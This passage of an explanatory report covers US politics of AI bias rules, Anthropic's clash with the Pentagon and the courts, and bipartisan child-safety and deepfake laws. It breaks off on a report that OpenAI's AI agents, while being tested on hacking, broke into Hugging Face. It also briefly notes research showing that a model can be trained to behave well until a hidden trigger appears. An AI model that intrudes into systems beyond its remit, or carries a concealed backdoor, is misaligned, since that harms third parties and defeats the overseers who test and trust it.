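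The June draft dropped both the ban on such refusals and the reference to DEI, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). But the neutrality duty became stricter. Contractors had previously needed to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that a system followed the principles, and now they had to ensure it. Officials could still keep their test questions secret, unless they used the results to penalise a contractor. Secrecy makes it harder for a company to train its model to pass, but it also means that a contractor cannot check beforehand whether the test is slanted.

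Companies and trade groups objected in more than 75 comments. One coalition of contractors wrote that firms supplying somebody else's model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality", according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). This objection is strong because a reseller can add a system prompt but usually cannot retrain the model, and no developer has produced a model that every test finds neutral. The data company Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

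GSA largely backed down in the final version of its policy. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that this version drops most mentions of "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on building in partisan or ideological judgements. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy and objectivity when it answers factual questions, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. Officials can still test for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may now suspend a model at any time. If they end a contract because of the vendor's failure, the vendor must pay to remove the system, up to 25% of the affected order's value.

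| | Duty on the vendor | Neutrality wording | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Executive order, July 2025** | Supply a model developed under both principles | Bars "ideological dogmas such as DEI" | Loss of the contract and the cost of removal |
| **Budget office, December 2025** | Provide four basic disclosures, and more if asked | Drops "such as DEI" | Loss of the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a breach |
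| **GSA draft, March 2026** | Make "commercial efforts" to follow the principles | Names DEI again | Suspension until fixed; cost of removal |
| **Energy Department, May 2026** | Ensure neutral default answers; test and correct | Covers any party, ideology or viewpoint | Withheld payment, suspension, loss of the contract |
| **GSA draft, June 2026** | Ensure that the model follows the principles | Bars "ideological dogma" in general | As in March, with a cap on removal costs |
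| **GSA final clause, October 2026** | Make "reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity | Mostly removed | Suspension at any time; removal costs capped at 25% of the order |

GSA announced the clause on 28 September 2026 and it took effect on 19 October, according to the law blog Inside Government Contracts. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", which lets an agency depart from its usual purchasing regulations before it completes a formal rule. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reported that GSA planned to add the clause to its main catalogue of standing contracts on 6 November. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is still to come. Trump's order remains in force, so GSA cannot abandon the two principles even though its contracts now barely mention them.

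### Missouri's letters

State officials can enforce consumer protection law, though they have no say over federal purchases. On 9 July 2025, two weeks before Trump's order, Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. His letter to Microsoft (Bailey, 2025) concerned chatbots that had put Trump last when asked to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. Bailey accused the companies of spreading "fake news", according to the Jewish news agency JTA. In a statement, he said that because the companies made millions of dollars a year from Missourians, he had authority to protect those customers from fraud and false advertising.

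The chatbots had cited Trump's use of the slur "shylock" and his association with Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist. Bailey cited the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states, the move of the American embassy to Jerusalem, and Trump's Jewish relatives. The facts on both lists don't settle where Trump belongs in the ranking, because that depends on how much weight one gives a president's words and company compared with his policy towards Israel. Bailey was therefore wrong to call the low ranking "objectively" false. The chatbots deserve some criticism too, since a good answer would have explained that the order depends on what one counts, but the request for a ranking did require them to put someone last.

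Bailey's legal argument resembled the one Montana's attorney general had made against Google over Gemini. It was weaker because Bailey was objecting to an opinion, while Montana could point to pictures that were plainly false.

There is no public sign that the letters led to a lawsuit before Bailey left office later in 2025. In *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech*, FIRE, a free-speech group that often defends conservatives, described the letter to OpenAI as a threat to investigate and an example of officials pressing developers to make answers fit the officials' political preferences.

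Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* contrasted Bailey's letters with an investigation by Jim Jordan, a Republican congressman. Jordan had subpoenaed 16 technology companies to learn whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor lawful speech in AI products. Bailey was now pressing several of the same companies to change what their products said about a president. A Republican can consistently object to both political bias in chatbots and secret government pressure, but it is hard to defend Bailey's letters while condemning the pressure Jordan was looking for.

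Attorneys general found much wider agreement when they complained about injured users. In December 2025, Iowa's Republican attorney general joined a bipartisan letter asking AI companies for better safeguards, particularly for vulnerable people (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children*, 2025).

### New priorities for government researchers

The Trump administration also changed what it wanted government researchers and their partners to study. The Biden administration had founded the US AI Safety Institute in 2023, inside the federal standards agency NIST, to test advanced models and develop testing methods. In March 2025 Wired reported that new instructions to the institute's outside partners no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness", and made reducing "ideological bias" a priority.

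Fairness and ideological bias are different research problems. A fairness researcher might check whether a hiring program rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men. A researcher looking for ideological bias might check whether a chatbot argues equally well for and against a tax cut. Both tests are worth doing, and a model could pass either one and fail the other. The new instructions promoted research on ideological bias, the main concern of conservatives, and dropped fairness, the main concern of AI ethics advocates.

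In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its staff continued to work on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so their work changed less than the new name suggests.

The administration's AI Action Plan, released the same day as the executive order, proposed removing references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a guide that companies use to find and reduce the risks of their systems. The framework is voluntary, so companies could still check for all three. But firms and agencies often borrow its wording for their own policies, so removing a topic makes it easier to neglect.

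The plan also called for the renamed Center to test Chinese models for Communist Party propaganda. In September 2025 the Center reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models it tested. This is useful evidence of slant on a subject where Democrats and Republicans largely agree, but it doesn't help settle whether American chatbots favour either party.

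The American government made one kind of bias a priority, but Britain had set the subject aside in February 2025. Its government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as AI helping people to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit other crimes. This suited researchers who worry about catastrophe, because it kept their work out of a partisan argument. But AI ethics advocates lost a well-funded public body that might have investigated discrimination by AI systems.

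### The case for the rules

Supporters point out that users cannot see what a company has told its chatbot. A civil servant who asks for a policy summary may pass a slanted answer to thousands of people without noticing. The government pays for the tool and is supposed to serve citizens of every party, so it has good reason to insist that vendors don't steer the tool's answers. A White House aide quoted in The Post Millennial's *Trump signs executive order banning government from using woke AI systems* said the administration wanted models that "give accurate information and accurate answers". The conservative activist Christopher Rufo celebrated the end of federal purchases of AI that defaults to "black George Washington".

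The argument applies equally to the instruction that made Grok talk about South Africa, so it doesn't depend on conservative politics. The order's remedy is also modest. Companies can keep their judgements if they disclose them, and refusing to do so breaks no law but loses them the government as a customer.

The rules only partly fit this case. To address hidden manipulation, a disclosure rule should require vendors to share their models' hidden instructions, but the budget office made that optional. The Energy Department's clause lets officials request these instructions, called system prompts, but it also requires neutral answers, which disclosure alone cannot guarantee.

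### The case against them

Critics object first to the wording. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says in *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) that she does not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She accepts that the government should test models for bias, but fears that officials could label content they dislike "ideological" and refuse to work with the model's vendor. Officials can also enforce the truth-seeking principle selectively. Every chatbot makes factual mistakes, so no vendor can fully satisfy a rule that its model "shall be truthful", and officials can choose whose mistakes to punish.

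Some critics welcomed GSA's retreat. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, responded "Hallelujah" to the removal of most of the "unbiased AI" language and said the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final version left less opportunity for "political weaponization", though an official could still try to pressure a vendor.

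A second objection is that the government is compelling speech. FIRE argues that "AI speech is speech", though American courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers. Even if it protects them fully, a buyer may normally specify what it wants, and an agency no more censors a vendor by ordering a neutral chatbot than by ordering a neutral encyclopaedia. The objection would be much stronger if officials punished a company for what its public chatbot said. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech the officials dislike. Bailey's threat comes much closer to such coercion than Trump's order does, because it concerned answers to the public and the companies could not avoid it by declining a contract.

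Federal purchasing can still influence the public versions. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) called the government the technology industry's biggest buyer and said companies would have to weigh content decisions against the administration's whims. Maintaining two versions costs money, so a company may prefer to make a single version that won't offend those in power. AP News' *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025) warned that the order encouraged companies to censor their chatbots and compared the order with China's approach. The comparison is fair as a warning about self-censorship, but Trump's order, unlike China's rules, doesn't cover chatbots offered to the public.

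There is some evidence about whether this pressure worked. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in the autumn of 2025, after the order and before the guidance. They may have wanted to reassure federal buyers, but ordinary customers were also complaining about bias. In The Washington Post's June 2026 test, several leading chatbots still gave more left-leaning than right-leaning answers. This suggests that companies had not rushed to please the administration, although nobody knows how the same models would have answered without the order.

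By early December 2026, GSA's clause had been in force for less than seven weeks, too short to judge how officials will use it. The clause lets them test for "other factors determined by the Government" and suspend a model whenever they choose. If it is still in force under a Democratic president, officials could use the same wording against Grok.

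## Why was a company that stresses safety called "woke"?

Trump's order against "woke AI" concerned chatbots' answers, but his harshest action against an AI company came from a dispute over military contracts. In February 2026 he called Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and kill people without a human decision.

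### Ties to Democrats and effective altruism

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and presented safety as the company's purpose. Several founders and early backers had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money. Many effective altruists consider an AI catastrophe one of the worst dangers facing humanity. Early investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who has given heavily to Democrats, and Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency executive later imprisoned for fraud. Anthropic also hired Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, backed Kamala Harris in 2024.

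Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration* that Anthropic's "public distance" from Trump set it apart from its competitors. By the spring of 2026, Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* was pointing readers to a separate story about the company's "Democratic ties".

These ties help explain why conservatives distrusted Anthropic, but they are poor evidence about its products or policies. Engineers who vote for Democrats can build an even-handed chatbot, and many Republicans want safety rules for AI.

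### Sacks's charges and Amodei's reply

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it used fear to win rules against its competitors. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that Sacks was answering a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, and that he held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy". Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

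404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reported that Sacks also accused Anthropic of producing "woke AI". He alleged that the company hoped to introduce it through regulation in Democratic states. This tied a complaint about chatbots' answers to one about state law, though a state can require safety tests without regulating what chatbots say about Trump.

Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and prominent Democratic donor, defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). His support probably made the partisan reading more convincing to Republicans.

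In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) replied that managing AI's effects on society should be "a matter of policy over politics". He pointed out that Anthropic had offered Claude to federal agencies for $1, hired people from both parties, put former Trump officials on an advisory council, and praised Trump's AI Action Plan. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed much of the plan but also asked for strict export controls and transparency rules.

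Amodei said he would prefer a single federal standard for AI but could not wait for Congress. Anthropic had therefore supported SB 53, a California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Amodei said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption.

The exemption is a good answer to the simplest form of Sacks's charge. A startup with revenue of $50 million doesn't have to do anything under SB 53, and the companies the law does cover include Google and Meta, which are far richer than Anthropic. The exemption doesn't answer a subtler version of the charge, which is that the law required little new from Anthropic, since it already published its safety protocols, and that California could lower the threshold later. But a company can profit from a rule and still sincerely think it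 wise, so Anthropic's interests don't determine whether SB 53 is a good law.

Amodei answered the charge of "woke AI" by comparing Claude with its rivals. He cited the conservative Manhattan Institute and the survey by Westwood and his colleagues to show that Claude was not "uniquely" biased. The Washington Post's later test, in 2026, supports him on that point, since Claude gave one-sided left-leaning answers far less often than ChatGPT and about as often as Grok. This comparison doesn't address the objection of a conservative who thinks the whole industry leans left, and Amodei conceded that no model was "fully politically balanced in every reply".

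*Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) reported that Amodei met Trump officials and senators of both parties in Washington in December to repair relations.

### The break with the Pentagon

By then Anthropic was already arguing with the Pentagon. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could neither enforce these limits technically nor see how the Pentagon was using Claude. The Pentagon didn't treat the limits as a security risk at the time. It gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July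 2025 it awarded the company a contract on the same terms as xAI's.

In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In a memo on 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. One section of the memo was headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

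American forces' capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January made matters worse. Press reports said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a contractor, about its technology's role in the operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the court record, in which Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, wrote that the incident made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software running. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to how the military had used Claude.

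Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could endanger military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions, on the ground that Claude was essential to national security. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because Hegseth would be calling Claude a danger to the military in one case and essential to national security in the other.

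Amodei refused in public on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump posted his attack and ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then posted about "corporate virtue-signaling" and "Silicon Valley ideology". He announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. That would have covered a firm that sells boots to the army and uses Claude for its accounts.

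Agencies began cutting off Claude that day, and within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. In a memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic for not supporting Trump, for supporting regulation and for holding to its red lines. He dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater".

Hegseth formalized the designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

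### What the courts decided

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, one from 2010 and one from 2018. Congress requires companies to challenge designations under the 2018 law in the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. By September 2026 it had won one and lost the other.

| | District court in San Francisco, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
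|---|---|---|
| **Law** | The 2010 law on military purchasing | The 2018 law on supply-chain security |
| **Risk it covers** | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation by any person, whatever the motive |
| **Could Anthropic interfere with Claude?** | Not once the Pentagon has deployed a model | Yes, when it trains each new version |
| **Why the Pentagon acted** | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
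| **Result** | Anthropic won | Anthropic lost, 2–1 |

The judges disagreed about the danger partly because they were considering different points in time. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model after delivering it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. Judge Gregory Katsas in Washington was thinking about the next model. At a hearing in May, he said that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The military needs new versions, and Anthropic decides how to train them.

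Katsas has a point, because testing can miss hidden behaviour. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that a developer can train a model to behave well until a particular trigger appears. But this risk applies to every company's models. The government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI, so its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic.

The judges also disagreed about the Pentagon's motives. Lin found that the government had retaliated against protected speech. She noted that the Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years, and that Michael, in his memo justifying the designation, complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Katsas, in the extract published in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), replied that Anthropic had campaigned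 for AI safety since its founding and had still won the $200 million contract, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company refused its terms.

The record supports parts of both accounts. Michael's memo lists the contract terms as well as the publicity, so both probably mattered. His friendly email of 4 March is consistent with a contract dispute but hard to reconcile with a real fear that Anthropic would sabotage military systems.

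The rulings only partly followed party lines. Biden appointed Lin (Fortune, 2026), and Trump appointed Katsas and Neomi Rao, who joined Katsas's opinion. But Karen Henderson, an appointee of the first President Bush, dissented. At the hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach." In her dissent, she argued that the 2018 law covers deception and subversion, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between obeying the Pentagon and being designated a security threat.

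Some conservatives and libertarians sided with Anthropic too. *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (Calvert, 2026), published on the website of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, criticised officials for "flimsy allegations". The libertarian Cato Institute joined FIRE and other free-speech advocates in the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which supported the company.

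On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed panels that sided with the executive.

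Anthropic's relationship with the government is contradictory for now. The Pentagon still excludes Claude from its supply chain under the 2018 law, but Lin's ruling blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Other officials have sought the company's help. In April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, a powerful new Anthropic model, and news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it. CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI.

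### Who should decide what the military does with AI?

The administration's best argument is that a company nobody elected shouldn't be able to forbid a lawful use of AI, because Americans elect a president and Congress to decide when to use force and whom the government may watch. Officials who break surveillance law answer to courts and to Congress, but voters cannot remove Amodei. People who like Anthropic's refusal can test the principle by imagining that Musk sold Grok to a Democratic president on condition that the military not use it for some lawful purpose he disliked.

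In practice, someone also has to interpret a contractual limit, perhaps in the middle of a battle. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He defended the ban on letting Claude choose whom to kill by saying it was not yet reliable enough. Mass surveillance worried him because AI enables it "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For instance, an agency may lawfully buy location records for millions of phones. Its staff could never have read them all, but an AI could use them to build a detailed account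 of each owner's life.

His argument about weapons is stronger than his argument about surveillance. Manufacturers routinely say what their products are unfit for, and Anthropic knows how Claude fails. The surveillance argument is a judgement about what the law ought to forbid, and the administration says vendors should leave such judgements to elected officials. The Pentagon has also said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). If so, the bans would have restricted the military little in practice, though officials could change their minds.

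Anthropic's best reply is that refusing to sell something is different from governing. It offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Hegseth said he had many to choose from. The democratic argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, but it doesn't justify punishing Anthropic's business with everyone else.

### Three disputes under one label

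Sacks, Trump and Hegseth between them attacked Anthropic over its chatbot's answers, its limits on military use and its support for regulation. A company's position on one of these is a poor guide to its position on the others. OpenAI, for example, accepted a Pentagon deal even though survey respondents had rated its models the most left-leaning of any company's.

Slanted answers had very little to do with the break. Neither Trump's post nor Hegseth's mentioned anything Claude had said to a user. In August 2025, a few weeks after the order against "woke AI", the General Services Administration agreed to offer Claude to all three branches of government. An administration worried mainly about slant would be unlikely to make that agreement, or to turn to OpenAI when it dropped Anthropic.

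The role of regulation is harder to judge. Amodei told his staff that Anthropic's support for stricter AI laws was one of the reasons the Pentagon excluded it, but the appeals court found that it was not. Sacks's attacks show that the White House resented Anthropic's position on state laws, but nobody has produced evidence that this resentment led to the designation.

A supporter of the administration could say that all three disputes arose because a small group of wealthy people in San Francisco think they know better than everyone else what chatbots should say, what soldiers may do and what other companies may build. That is a coherent complaint about power, and many people on the left share it. "Woke" is a poor name for it, because limits on spying and on autonomous weapons have nothing to do with progressive views on race or sex. The word may also discourage conservatives who distrust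 government surveillance from supporting limits on it.

### Criticism from other directions

By late 2026 critics were also attacking Anthropic as too reckless. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophic risks, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported that the signers ranged from AI safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

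The statement accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited its decision to drop unilateral commitments to pause development. Anthropic made that decision in February 2026, the same month it defied the Pentagon by refusing to loosen its limits on the department. Amodei did announce a delay to the company's next model at the end of November.

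The signers are varied enough that the statement is hard to dismiss as partisan, but they may agree on little else. A safety researcher and an accelerationist who want opposite things from Congress might both sign, one believing that Anthropic is moving too fast and the other that its reputation for safety gives it undeserved influence over policy.

A week later, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decisions to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, whose companies compete with Anthropic, argued for keeping humans in charge without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

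Amodei told Newsweek it was "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its report. Amodei distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car.

His denial is consistent with what he told the Pentagon, which was that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. But that objection weakens as the technology improves. His distinction is also clearer for cars than for much of what governments do. An AI that decides which asylum claims to grant, for example, is both completing a task and governing.

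## Which AI failures alarmed both parties?

Republicans and Democrats reacted with similar alarm when chatbots harmed children, when people used AI to make fake sexual pictures of classmates, and when AI agents broke into another company's computers. These cases suggest that not every AI failure becomes a partisan story. Politicians still disagreed about what to do, but often with members of their own party.

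### Chatbots and children

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intimate conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after telling ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts. Both families sued. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes a Colorado girl who began using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year.

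Chat records show what a chatbot wrote to a child, but not whether the child would have lived without it. OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death and said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. His parents say it also helped him plan his suicide. Politicians could act without settling whether the chatbot was to blame, because neither party defends a chatbot that discusses suicide methods with a teenager.

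In August 2025 Reuters published extracts from Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which said it was acceptable to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages mistaken and removed them. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation the next day, and Democratic senators also condemned the company. The leak was worse for Meta than a screenshot of a bad chatbot reply would have been, because staff had written and approved the rule.

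The same document let chatbots write an argument that Black people are less intelligent than white people, but most of the senators' public anger was about chatbots flirting with children. Both are indefensible, but politicians on the left and right already disagreed about what chatbots may say on race, and they had no such dispute about flirting with children.

Setzer's mother and Raine's father testified to a subcommittee chaired by Hawley in September 2025. The next month Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act. It would ban AI companions (chatbots that imitate a friend or partner) for minors, and make companies criminally liable if their chatbots engage in sexual conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026 while bereaved parents watched, according to *Senator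 Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office. The vote was 22–0, according to Medill. In *Blumenthal Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children From AI Chatbots Approved*, from Blumenthal's office, he said he was "done with 'trust us'" after the experience of letting social media companies regulate themselves.

Several other bills also won support from both parties in 2026.

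| Bill | Main sponsors | Main idea | Vote in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GUARD Act** | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Ban AI companions for minors | 22–0 in committee |
| **CHATBOT Act** | Cruz (R), Schatz (D) | Give parents control over children's use | Voice vote in committee |
| **Youth AI Privacy Act** | Markey (D) | Limit manipulative design; ban advertising to minors through chatbots | Voice vote in committee |
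| **Kids Online Safety Act** | Blackburn (R), Blumenthal (D) | Make platforms design with children's safety in mind | Voice vote in committee |
| **KIDS Act** | Guthrie (R), Pallone (D) | Among much else, make chatbots disclose that they are AI | 267–117 in the House |

The four bills other than the GUARD Act show that lawmakers who shared the same alarm could support many different remedies. The Miami Herald reported that Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, voted for Hawley's ban days after introducing a milder bill that relies on parents. Senators also risk little by voting for a bill in committee. Even an earlier Kids Online Safety Act that the full Senate passed 91–3 in 2024 never became law.

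The House vote on the KIDS Act was more contentious. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported that an earlier version had advanced along party lines and Guthrie and Pallone then negotiated a compromise. The compromise left out the Senate bill's duty of care, which would require platforms to design their products with children's safety as a primary consideration. Two Democratic senators, Blumenthal and Maria Cantwell, urged the House to reject it, and Cantwell called it "bad legislation with a good title". A bipartisan group of 44 attorneys general feared it would weaken their power to enforce stronger state protections. The dispute was mainly between the House and the Senate, and between the federal government and the states.

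Child safety can still divide the parties when a bill affects what children may read. The Center for Democracy & Technology warned that the Kids Online Safety Act would lead platforms to censor material that LGBTQ+ teenagers rely on, according to K-12 Dive. Senator Marsha Blackburn, the bill's Republican sponsor, told critics who called its safeguards too complicated that "we don't believe you". Liu (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*, reported that senators at the same committee meeting in August split 15–13 on age checks for pornography sites. The committee has 15 Republicans and 13 Democrats, so the vote was probably along party lines.

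Some critics reject the alarm. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report from a technology think tank, Ambrose (2026) warned of a "moral panic". Ambrose argued that bans and age checks had not worked well for social media and would cut children off from useful tools. The report preferred parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. This is a reasonable argument against banning all AI companions, but a weaker one against penalizing a company whose chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide.

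Bipartisan support doesn't make a bill strict, either. States have introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills, and McQue found technology companies helping to write such laws while seeking exemptions for some of their main products. Senator Ed Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act originally let families sue companies that broke its rules, but senators removed the right to sue before approving the bill, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026).

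### Sexual deepfakes

In October 2023 a boy at a Texas high school used AI to turn ordinary photographs of girls into fake nudes and shared them on Snapchat. One of the girls, 14-year-old Elliston Berry, and her mother spent nearly nine months trying to get the pictures removed, and succeeded only after Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, contacted Snapchat. Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, then sponsored the Take It Down Act.

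The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to publish an intimate picture of a real person without consent, whether genuine or made with AI. Offenders face up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Platforms must remove such a picture within 48 hours of a valid request. The Senate passed the bill without objection in February 2025, the House passed it 409–2 in April, and Trump signed it in May.

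Both House votes against the Take It Down Act came from Republicans, Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Eric Burlison of Missouri. Massie thought the law would be easy to abuse. Civil liberties groups shared that worry, because the 48-hour deadline encourages platforms to delete images before checking the complaint, and the law sets no penalty for false requests. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which had campaigned for years to make publishing intimate images without consent a crime, also criticised the removal rule. Trump strengthened the critics' case in March 2025 when he told Congress that he would use the law himself, because he said nobody was treated worse online. He may have been joking, but that month he also dismissed the Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the removal rule.

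This objection is serious, and both libertarians on the right and digital rights groups on the left raised it, but they lost overwhelmingly.

The law also required little of AI developers. It punishes people who publish the pictures and imposes duties on platforms that host them, but a company doesn't break it just by selling a tool that undresses people in photographs. Meta, Google and Snap supported it. The 409–2 vote is therefore strong evidence that both parties wanted to help the victims, but only weak evidence that they would agree to restrain AI developers.

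### The break-in at Hugging Face

The third case happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. Hundreds of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets.

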